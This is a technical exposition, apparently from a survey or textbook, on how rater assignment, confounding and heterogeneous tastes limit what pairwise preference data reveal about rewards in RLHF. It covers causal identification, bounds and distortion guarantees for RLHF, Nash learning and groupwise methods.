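Repeats across conditions reveal effects that cancel out in the overall win probability. Let p be a rater's chance of picking the long answer when rested and q the chance when tired. Two rested answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², two tired answers with probability q² + (1 − q)², and one of each with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). The mean of the first two minus the third is exactly

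(p − q)².

For Ann the three rates are 91, 61 and 29 per cent, and the result is 0.47, roughly the square of 0.68. Ordinary noise lowers agreement both within and across conditions, so it can't produce a difference between the two. If fatigue pushes half the raters towards short answers and half towards long ones, the overall win probability may not change, but the mean of (p − q)² will be positive. Such a result would also show that Goldin and Reck's assumption of a common direction is false.

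The developer needs to assign raters at random to the four sequences: rested twice, tired twice, rested then tired, and tired then rested. The interval between the two answers should be the same in each. If raters in all four groups are then equally likely to copy their first answer from memory, the copying shrinks any difference between the groups but can't create one.

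## Raters and items that are not matched at random

Showing each rater the pairs in random order doesn't help if different kinds of rater receive different pairs in the first place. Suppose half of all raters are experts and half are novices. Experts prefer a thorough answer to a short one 80 per cent of the time and novices 40 per cent, on every topic. If experts judge 90 per cent of the legal prompts and 10 per cent of the cooking prompts, thorough answers win

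0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76

of the legal comparisons and

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.44

of the cooking comparisons. A Bradley-Terry fit then puts the reward of the thorough answer 1.15 above that of the short one for law and 0.24 below it for cooking. A policy trained on these rewards would favor thorough answers about law and short ones about cooking, although no rater's taste depends on the topic. If experts and novices each judged half the prompts on both topics, both shares would be 60 per cent.

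Uneven assignment can also reverse a real difference. Suppose both groups like thorough answers slightly more for cooking than for law, with experts choosing them 85 per cent of the time for cooking and novices 45 per cent. Raters overall still choose them 76 per cent of the time for law and only 49 per cent for cooking.

Most identification results assume that raters and items are matched at random. For example, the theorem of Fox and colleagues on choices among three options requires raters' weights to be independent of the features they see. But developers often match raters to topics on purpose. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 40,000 comparisons in which people with relevant degrees judged science prompts, software engineers judged code and fluent speakers judged other languages. According to *HelpSteer3* (2025), which covers the same prompts,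 the vendor picked out the science prompts by hand and sent them to specialists.

A different vendor supplied the raters for the multilingual prompts, and their labels cluster around "slightly better", while labels for the other prompts cluster around "better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained raters differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier because they came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users volunteered. The code prompts also came from ShareGPT, but the first vendor's raters labeled them much as they labeled their other prompts. This slightly favors the vendor explanation, though people may have sent ChatGPT harder questions about code. If raters from both vendors had judged some of the same prompts, comparing their labels could separate the two explanations.

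### Three conditions for a causal reading

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat each item, meaning a prompt with two answers, like a treatment in a medical trial. Every rater has a potential label for every item, including items they never see. Three conditions together let a developer learn the average potential label from the recorded ones:

- Consistency: the recorded label is the one that the rater would give if assigned that item. This fails if the choice also depends on something outside the item, such as the previous pair.
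- No unobserved confounding: which items a rater receives is independent of the labels that the rater would give.
- Overlap: every item has some chance of reaching a rater. If the developer analyses experts and novices separately, each group must have some chance of receiving every item.

Let L(i) be a rater's potential label for item i, equal to 1 if the rater would prefer the first answer and 0 otherwise. Then

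E[L(i)] = E[L(i) | the rater received i] = E[recorded label | item i].

The first equality requires overlap and no confounding, and the second requires consistency. The first equality fails in the example because the average potential label for a legal item is 0.60 across all raters but 0.76 among the raters who receive a legal item.

Overlap can't hold for exact texts, because there are far more possible texts than labels. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that rewards depend on a limited set of features. They require every combination of these features to occur, but some combinations are rare, such as an answer that is both complete and very short.

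The researchers tested the effect of such correlations on UltraFeedback, a data set in which GPT-4 scored answers on several qualities. A formula chose the winner of each pair, giving truthfulness a weight of 1/4 and following instructions a weight of 3/4. The researchers then trained reward models on 15,000 pairs at a time, varying the correlation between the two qualities. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs of the same kind fell only from 69.3 to 67.6 per cent. On pairs where one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, accuracy fell from 64.5 to 57.8 per cent.

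Only pairs in which each option is better on one of the two qualities show the relative weight of those qualities. If the differences in quality are normally distributed with correlation ρ, the share of such pairs is 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 50 per cent when ρ is 0 and 14 per cent when it is 0.9. Because some of these pairs remain, unlimited data would still identify the weights.

### When the objective matches the prompt

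A second experiment added raters with different objectives. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, answers to ordinary requests are judged for helpfulness, and answers to prompts that try to elicit harmful content are judged for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues had added artificial labels for each kind of prompt based on the other objective. Using these, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built training sets of 30,000 comparisons in which the objective matched the type of prompt in 50 to 100 per cent of cases.

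The table compares two of their reward models. The simple model takes the rater's objective as an extra input. The adversarial model computes one set of features for both objectives and a separate reward for each objective. Its training penalises features that let a second network predict the objective.

| Objective matches prompt in training | Simple model, matched test pairs | Simple model, mismatched | Adversarial model, matched | Adversarial model, mismatched |
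|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9% | 60.0% | 66.3% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 62.5% | 58.4% | 67.6% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 55.9% | 68.4% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 64.1% | 54.9% | 68.4% | 53.5% |

Stronger matching improved both models' results on matched pairs but worsened them on mismatched ones, so a developer who tested only on held-out data from the original collection would see an improvement. The adversarial design helped as long as some mismatched examples remained, but without any, it did slightly worse than the simple model.

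Both models were given each rater's objective, so the experiment shows the harm from poor overlap, not from hidden confounding. The problem is harder for a developer who doesn't know the objectives.

### Users who write their own prompts

Hidden confounding is likely when the person who judges the answers also wrote the prompt. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts ask about niche topics and receive answers full of jargon, which they like more than other users would. Their expertise affects both the item and the label, which violates the second condition. Overlap also fails if other users never ask these questions.

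This way of collecting data is common. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that Meta asked the annotators for Llama 2 to write a prompt first, and that Meta didn't publish how many annotators it used or their demographics. Outsiders therefore can't check which kinds of people judged which topics.

PRISM's participants also wrote their own prompts, but the dataset records their demographics. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) sorts the opening prompts into 22 topics and tests whether gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predict the topic. It found that 11 per cent of the coefficients were significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1 per cent. Older people, for instance, asked more about elections and travel. The paper warns that groups may therefore appear to prefer different models only because they ask about different things. Later in a conversation,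 participants compared two answers from the model they had rated highest at the start, so their tastes also influenced which answers they saw.

Overlap in PRISM is better than these results might suggest. In 84 per cent of the clusters of similar prompts, the participants were at least as diverse as a random sample would be. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious people asked whether God exists. People still disagreed about answers when the prompt was the same. Comparing matched prompts removes the effect of the topic, but religious people who ask a chatbot this question may not be typical of religious people.

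### Random assignment and recorded traits

Assigning prompts to raters at random gives every topic the same mix of raters, even if nobody records who is an expert. But novices then judge half the legal answers, and some of their choices will reflect mistaken beliefs about the law.

A developer who knows which raters are experts can send them 90 per cent of the legal prompts and correct for this afterwards by giving the two groups' shares equal weight, which yields 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 60 per cent, for each topic. The correction reduces precision, because each of the few novice labels gets a large weight. With 1,000 legal labels, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, compared with 1.5 under random assignment, and matching the precision of random assignment would take about 2.7 times as many labels. If novices judged no legal prompts, no weighting could recover their preferences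 on that topic.

The same adjustment works for existing data if the recorded traits capture everything that affects both the assignment and the choices. An imperfect record helps little. Suppose expertise is recorded correctly for a random 80 per cent of raters in each group. After adjustment, thorough answers still appear to win 73 per cent of legal comparisons and 47 per cent of cooking comparisons. The false gap between topics shrinks only from 32 percentage points to 27, because most of the raters recorded as novices on legal prompts are really experts.

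Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest inferring raters' objectives from their demographics, past interactions or written reasons for their choices. HelpSteer3-Preference already collects reasons of 10 to 50 words. But a reason written after the choice depends on the answers being compared as well as on the rater. Two people with the same objective may give different reasons because they saw different pairs, so sorting raters by their reasons can introduce a new bias. Sorting them by traits recorded before the task avoids this problem.

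### Comparisons within one rater

Linking each rater's answers removes the effect of lasting differences between raters, even if those differences are unrecorded. In the main example, every expert chooses the thorough answer 80 per cent of the time on both topics and every novice 40 per cent, so comparing each rater's legal and cooking choices correctly shows no effect of topic. The comparison requires raters who judge both topics and whose state doesn't change between them. If experts judge legal prompts in the morning and cooking prompts later, when they are tired, fatigue will look like an effect of topic. The comparison measures only the difference between topics, not the share of the whole population that prefers thorough answers.

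Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, used this method to find out why visitors to Chatbot Arena became harder to please. They studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. On the same pair, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an overall average of 17.1 per cent. The rise was 1.90 points a month within the same voter and 2.30 within the same voter on the same pair, so a change in who visited the site cannot explain all of it. People who arrived later also added to the rise, because they were harsher from their first recorded vote.

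A changing pool of voters therefore can't explain the whole rise. It is less clear whether the voters' standards changed or their questions did, because the platform draws the models but visitors write the prompts. Chen and colleagues found the same rise after adjusting for labels of each prompt's language, content and difficulty, though these labels may miss subtler changes. They also identified voters by network address, which several people can share. Votes that named a winner, the kind used to train reward models, were more stable, and in 2024 the stronger model's share of them showed no trend.

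### Instruments from demand estimation

Economists face similar confounding when prices respond to a quality that buyers notice but the analyst can't observe. Suppose the log odds of buying a brand of coffee are 2q − p, where q is the hidden quality and p is the price in dollars. If one brand's quality is higher by 1 and its maker charges a dollar more, its log odds are higher by 1. An analyst who compared the two brands would conclude that buyers like high prices. The analyst can avoid this error by using an instrument, a variable that affects the price but is otherwise unrelated to demand. For example, if higher transport costs add a dollar to the price of the same coffee, the log odds fall by 1, which is the true effect of price.

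Berry and Haile (2022), in *Nonparametric Identification of Differentiated Products Demand Using Micro Data*, prove that instruments can identify demand without the logit formula if they satisfy exclusion and completeness. Exclusion means that the instruments are unrelated to the average hidden quality, given the other recorded features of the market. Completeness means that they move prices in enough different ways to distinguish any two possible effects of price. Besides costs, Berry and Haile suggest using the price of the same good in other markets and the demographics of a market, which affect how much firms charge. They note that demographics can fail as an instrument if people choose where to live for reasons related to their tastes. Raters may choose their topics for similar reasons.

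With records of individual buyers, the analyst needs instruments only for prices and not also for quantities, which halves the number required. Buyers in the same market face the same hidden qualities, so differences between their choices can't come from those qualities. One market is still not enough for the full result, because prices don't vary within it. The reasoning about hidden qualities also applies to text, because raters who judge the same pair face the same hidden qualities.

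Instruments for features of a text are much harder to find, because almost any change to how a model writes affects several features at once. A change in transport costs, by contrast, leaves the coffee as it was. Suppose a developer randomly instructs a model to write more and uses the instruction as an instrument for length. If the extra words lower an answer's log odds by 0.1 but the answer also gains a useful fact that raises them by 0.6, the analyst will attribute the net increase of 0.5 to length. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar mention an attempt to use a pretrained reward model as an instrument. But such a model scores the same text that raters read, and it may have learned from choices with the same confounding.

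An instrument for the assignment of raters is more plausible. Suppose the labels are anonymous, but staff records show that a shortage of experts reduced their share of legal comparisons from 90 to 50 per cent. If thorough answers then won 60 per cent of the time instead of 76, dividing the 16-point fall by the 40-point change in the experts' share implies that experts choose thorough answers 40 percentage points more often than novices do. This calculation assumes that the shortage changed neither the prompts nor how the remaining raters chose, but people who cover for absent colleagues may be hurried. A developer who controls the assignment could avoid these doubts by randomising it.

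Even a valid instrument would not remove differences in the mix of raters. *Reinterpreting demand estimation* (Chen, 2025) shows that Berry and Haile's models require the same relationship between possible outcomes in every market. The models allow tastes to differ among buyers within a market, but they don't allow the mix of tastes to differ between markets in ways the recorded data don't capture. Legal and cooking prompts are like two markets that differ in this way if nobody records which raters are experts. Dunker, Hoderlein and Kaido (2022), in *Nonparametric Identification of Random Coefficients in Endogenous and Heterogeneous Aggregate Demand Models*, recover the full distribution of tastes and let prices depend on hidden quality in any way, but they also assume that this distribution is the same in every market. They note that the distribution is only weakly identified, which makes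 estimates numerically unstable.

### What random assignment leaves unresolved

Random assignment gives 60 per cent for both topics in the main example, but this is still a win probability averaged over hidden states, so it has the same limits as any anonymous comparison. In the 70/30 population, A would win most perfectly randomised comparisons even though B has the higher average reward. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar state that their three conditions identify the difference in rewards, but their formula for this difference holds only if it is the same for all raters. When raters differ, the conditions identify the win probability instead.

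Randomising the features of the answers as well doesn't solve this problem. Political scientists run conjoint experiments, in which people choose between candidates with randomly drawn attributes. *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) shows that the average effect of an attribute can indicate the opposite of what most people prefer.

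For example, suppose raters choose without noise and each answer is either thorough or short, and either friendly or curt, in all four combinations. Sixty per cent of raters care first about friendliness and then prefer short answers, while 40 per cent care first about thoroughness and then prefer friendly answers. Against a randomly drawn rival, counting identical answers as a tie, thorough answers win 52.5 per cent of the time and short ones 47.5 per cent. But when a thorough answer and a short one are equally friendly, 60 per cent of raters choose the short one.

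## Bounds and choices when the reward stays unidentified

Even with perfect random assignment, a developer may have one win probability and many average rewards that fit it. In 1989, Charles Manski began a research programme in which analysts report every value that fits in such cases. The analyst starts with the data and no assumptions beyond how the sampling works, then adds assumptions one at a time and shows how much each narrows the range. According to *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, the analysis may end with a single value, but that isn't the goal. The economists Koopmans and Reiersøl warned in 1950 against choosing assumptions just because they make a quantity identifiable.

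### Every average that fits one win probability

Suppose that A wins 51.7 per cent of choices against B, that all raters are equally precise, and that nobody's reward difference exceeds a limit L in either direction. Each rater is then a point on the logistic curve, with their reward difference d in favor of A on the horizontal axis and their chance of choosing A, σ(d), on the vertical axis. The average of these points has the raters' average reward difference as its horizontal position and A's win probability as its height. Depending on how the raters differ, it can lie anywhere in the convex hull of the curve between −L and L, which is the smallest region without dents that contains that part of the curve. The average reward differences that fit the data are therefore the horizontal positions of the points in this region at height 0.517.

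At that height, the left edge of the region is a straight line. It starts at the lower end of the curve, where d = −L, and touches the curve again at some point t, where line and curve have the same slope:

(σ(t) − σ(−L))/(t + L) = σ′(t).

For L = 4 the solution is t = 1.54, with a slope of 0.1454. The line starts at a height of σ(−4) = 0.018, so it reaches 0.517 at

−4 + (0.517 − 0.018)/0.1454 = −0.57.

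The right edge has the same slope and ends at d = 4, where the height is 0.982. It passes through 0.517 at

4 − (0.982 − 0.517)/0.1454 = 0.80.

Any average from −0.57 to 0.80 fits the observed choices, so they don't determine whether raters favor A or B on average. The average is lowest when 62 per cent of raters favor A by 1.54 and 38 per cent favor B by 4, and highest when 42 per cent favor A by 4 and 58 per cent favor B by 1.54. The 70/30 population, with an average of −0.5, is near the lower end. A smaller limit on preference strength narrows the range quickly.

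| Limit L | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −2.14 | 2.53 |
| 4 | −0.57 | 0.80 |
| 2 | −0.05 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Any limit below about 1.6 is enough to show that the sign favors A. But a limit of 1.6 means no rater would choose either answer more than 83 per cent of the time, which is hard to believe when some raters care a lot.

The analyst could instead keep L = 4 and assume that tastes are symmetric around their average. The range then runs from 0.07, where everyone agrees, to 0.55, where half the raters favor A by 4 and half favor B by 2.90. This range is much narrower, but it excludes the true average of the 70/30 population.

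A range that includes zero doesn't determine which answer to choose. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) studies decisions like this, where the best action depends on the sign of a payoff and the data give only bounds on it. One rule judges each option by its worst case, but *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) points out that this can be conservative and may fail to produce a recommendation. Another rule minimizes the largest possible loss. With L = 4, choosing A loses at most 0.57 and choosing B at most 0.80, so this rule favors A. A policy that gives A 59 per cent of the time and B otherwise reduces the largest expected loss further, to 0.33.

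### The loss that no method can avoid

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average reward a training method can lose when there are many answers. Each rater has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). They call β the Bradley-Terry temperature, although a higher β means less noise. β plays the same role as the limit L, because the reward difference β(u(x) − u(y)) cannot exceed β.

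The distortion of a method is the highest average utility that any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy that the method trains, in the worst case over all populations and with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 means that the method may lose half of the achievable utility. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

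D = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is about half of β when β is large.

To see why, let β be 4, so that D is 2.07, and suppose that there are many answers. For 17 per cent of raters, one special answer has a utility of 1 and all others have 0. For the other 83 per cent, the special answer has a utility of 0 and all others have 0.1. The special answer then wins

0.17 · σ(4) + 0.83 · σ(−0.4) = 0.50

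of its comparisons, and all other pairs tie as well. Every choice looks like a coin toss, so no method can find the special answer except by luck. Its average utility is 0.17, about twice the 0.083 of any other answer. If we make the majority's utility smaller than 0.1 and adjust the group sizes to keep the ties, the ratio rises towards 2.07.

A method that links several choices from each rater might find the special answer. But Gölz and colleagues show that the bound still applies to any method that gives at most an equal share of the probability to an answer that loses to every other answer. This class includes standard RLHF and most voting rules that people consider reasonable.

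### Why Nash learning attains the bound

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) replaces the reward model with a game between two policies, each trained to win more comparisons than the other. It produces a policy that no other permitted policy beats on average. Such a policy may have to choose among answers at random. For example, if answer A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all equally often, the policy gives each answer a third of the time.

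The proof that NLHF's distortion is at most D uses two straight lines on the logistic curve. Let k = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β, the slope of the line that joins the curve's midpoint to its height at β. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(β(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ β(u/4 − k·v).

If u is larger than v, the curve lies below its tangent at zero, whose slope is 1/4. If u is smaller, the curve lies below the line with slope k. Since k is less than 1/4, the inequality holds in both cases. Averaging over raters replaces u and v with the average utilities of two answers or two policies. If the first wins at least half of the comparisons, the left side is not negative, so the second's average utility is at most D = 1/(4k) times the first's.

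The NLHF policy wins at least half of its comparisons against every permitted policy, including the best one, even though the developer doesn't know which one is best. This guarantee holds regardless of which pairs the raters saw, and it also holds when both policies must stay close to a reference model.

RLHF has no such guarantee. When there is no limit on how far the policy may move, RLHF chooses the answer with the highest Borda score. This answer does well on average against other answers but may lose to the best one. RLHF's distortion can reach about β, twice the minimum, and is at most D². The losses can be far greater when the policy must stay near a reference model. The following example, with β = 8, is based on a proof by Gölz and colleagues.

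| Share of raters | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.88% | 0.125 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.12% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.125 | 0.0012 | 0.9988 |

Suppose almost all comparisons in the data involve C, but the reference model almost never writes C, so the policy can effectively choose only between A and B. Against C, A wins 0.151 per cent of the time and B wins 0.153 per cent, so the fitted reward is higher for B. RLHF then chooses B, although A's average utility is about 100 times B's. NLHF instead uses the few direct comparisons between A and B, of which A wins 73 per cent, so it favours A.

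In the 70/30 population, NLHF always gives A because A wins 51.7 per cent of choices, even though B has the higher average utility. If β is 4 and each rater's less preferred answer has a utility of 0, A's average utility is 0.175 and B's is 0.3, which is 1.71 times as high. This ratio is within the guarantee of 2.07, but it depends on the level of utility, which choices don't identify. If the majority's utilities were 1 and 0.75 instead of 0.25 and 0, the choice probabilities would be the same, but the ratio would be 1.18.

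### Guarantees for each group

A policy with high average utility may still serve some groups badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantee to groups that the developer lists in advance, such as beginners or users over 60. Groups may overlap, so training a separate policy for each one would leave open which policy to use for someone who belongs to several. Their method, GLHF, trains one policy that takes a user's group memberships into account, and needs only one comparison per user. As data accumulate, its distortion is at most D in every group at once, measured against the best single policy for that group. The number of comparisons required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but a group that makes up 1 per cent of users needs about ten times as many comparisons in total as one that makes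 up 10 per cent.

If everyone in a group has the same favorite answer and the policy can give it, the loss in that group shrinks to zero. Since no member prefers any other answer to the favorite, a policy can win half of its comparisons against the favorite only by giving that answer or one that members like equally well. This holds even if other groups have different favorites. If group membership is unrelated to taste, no method can guarantee a loss below D.

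Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison from each person in the training data. With β = 4, the group that fared worst had an average ratio of 1.09 under GLHF and 1.27 under NLHF. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played different personas and rated six explanations of why the sky is blue. The corresponding ratios were 1.06 under GLHF and 1.32 under NLHF.

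### How rare the worst cases are

These ratios are well below the worst-case value of 2.07, which supports the objection that the worst cases are rare. But the coffee test wasn't demanding. When the simulated choices contained no noise, an untrained policy that picked a coffee at random had a worst-group ratio of 1.12, better than NLHF's 1.28. No method can lose much if people like all the options about equally. The tests also treat ratings as utilities in a common unit, which is the assumption that choices cannot support.

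In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) trace RLHF's exponential losses to a mismatch between the answers raters compare and those the reference model writes. When there is no mismatch and extreme fitted rewards are capped, RLHF's distortion is at most a constant times β. They infer that differences between users don't usually make RLHF break down. But their theorem limits the size of the loss and doesn't establish how often large losses occur. The mismatch could be large for a developer who trains on public comparisons of other models' answers.

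In the worst case, a few people have a lot at stake and most people have a slight preference the other way. The question about financial aid fits this description much better than a choice between coffees does.

### Assumptions that choices can refute

Some of the assumptions that narrow the range have consequences that a developer can check.

| Assumption | Data that could refute it |
|---|---|
| One Bradley-Terry reward fits all the choices | Anonymous comparisons that form a cycle |
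| Every rater has a stable ranking, and the mix of rankings is the same for every pair | Anonymous comparisons of three or more answers |
| No reward difference exceeds L | Repeated answers from each rater |
| Tastes are symmetric around the average | Many repeated answers from each rater, if all are equally precise |
| All raters are equally precise | No choices between answers |

For example, if L is 1.6, at most 16 per cent of raters should choose B ten times in a row. In the 70/30 population 25 per cent do, which would refute the limit, provided raters don't just repeat an answer they remember.

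The assumption of stable rankings has the longest history. Block and Marschak (1959), in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, developed the idea that choice frequencies come from a distribution over rankings, now called random utility. Anyone who ranks A above B must also rank A above C or C above B, so

P(A beats B) ≤ P(A beats C) + P(C beats B).

If every rater has a stable ranking, the share who choose A over B cannot exceed the share who choose A over C plus the share who choose C over B. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70 per cent of the time, the first share is 0.7 and the other two add up to only 0.6, so no population with stable rankings could have made these choices. If each beats the next two thirds of the time instead, the two sides are equal and such a population exists. *Matrix Rationalization via Partial Orders* (Totschnig, Vasishta and Vetta,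 2024) reports that checking this inequality for every three answers is a complete test with up to five answers, but not with six or more. It also reports that researchers have looked for a concise general condition for over 60 years.

The method in Kitamura and Stoye (2016), *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*, doesn't need such a condition. It lists every possible type of stable preference and finds the mixture of types that comes closest to the observed choices. A simulation then tests whether chance could explain the remaining gap. When they applied the method to British household spending, the estimated choices usually didn't fit any mixture exactly, but the gap was never statistically significant. When raters compare answers, each type is a ranking of those answers, so there are 6 types for three answers, 720 for six and more than 3.6 million for ten.

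*Nonparametric Counterfactuals in Random Utility Models* (Kitamura and Stoye, 2019) shows that the same calculation gives bounds on comparisons nobody has made. If A beats B 70 per cent of the time and B beats C 80 per cent, stable rankings imply only that A beats C at least half the time. The Bradley-Terry model gives a single value, about 90.3 per cent, but all the added precision comes from its assumed formula.

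Passing the test reveals little about the reward. *Revealed Stochastic Preference* (2018) notes that random utility may describe variation within one person or differences between people. Every population of Bradley-Terry raters passes, because adding Gumbel terms to each rater's rewards ranks the answers. The 70/30 population and its look-alike therefore both pass, although their average rewards have opposite signs. The identical raters with uneven attention from the earlier example also pass, so an analyst could mistake their oversights for differences in taste.

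The test doesn't even identify the mix of rankings. If half the raters rank the answers ABC and half rank them CBA, every pair ties, and the same happens if all six rankings are equally common. Choices from larger sets of answers would distinguish these two populations, but *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) cites a 1998 result by Peter Fishburn that the mix is generally not unique even then. Even if a developer knew how many raters hold each ranking, the average reward would remain unidentified, because a ranking doesn't show how strongly a rater prefers one answer to the next.
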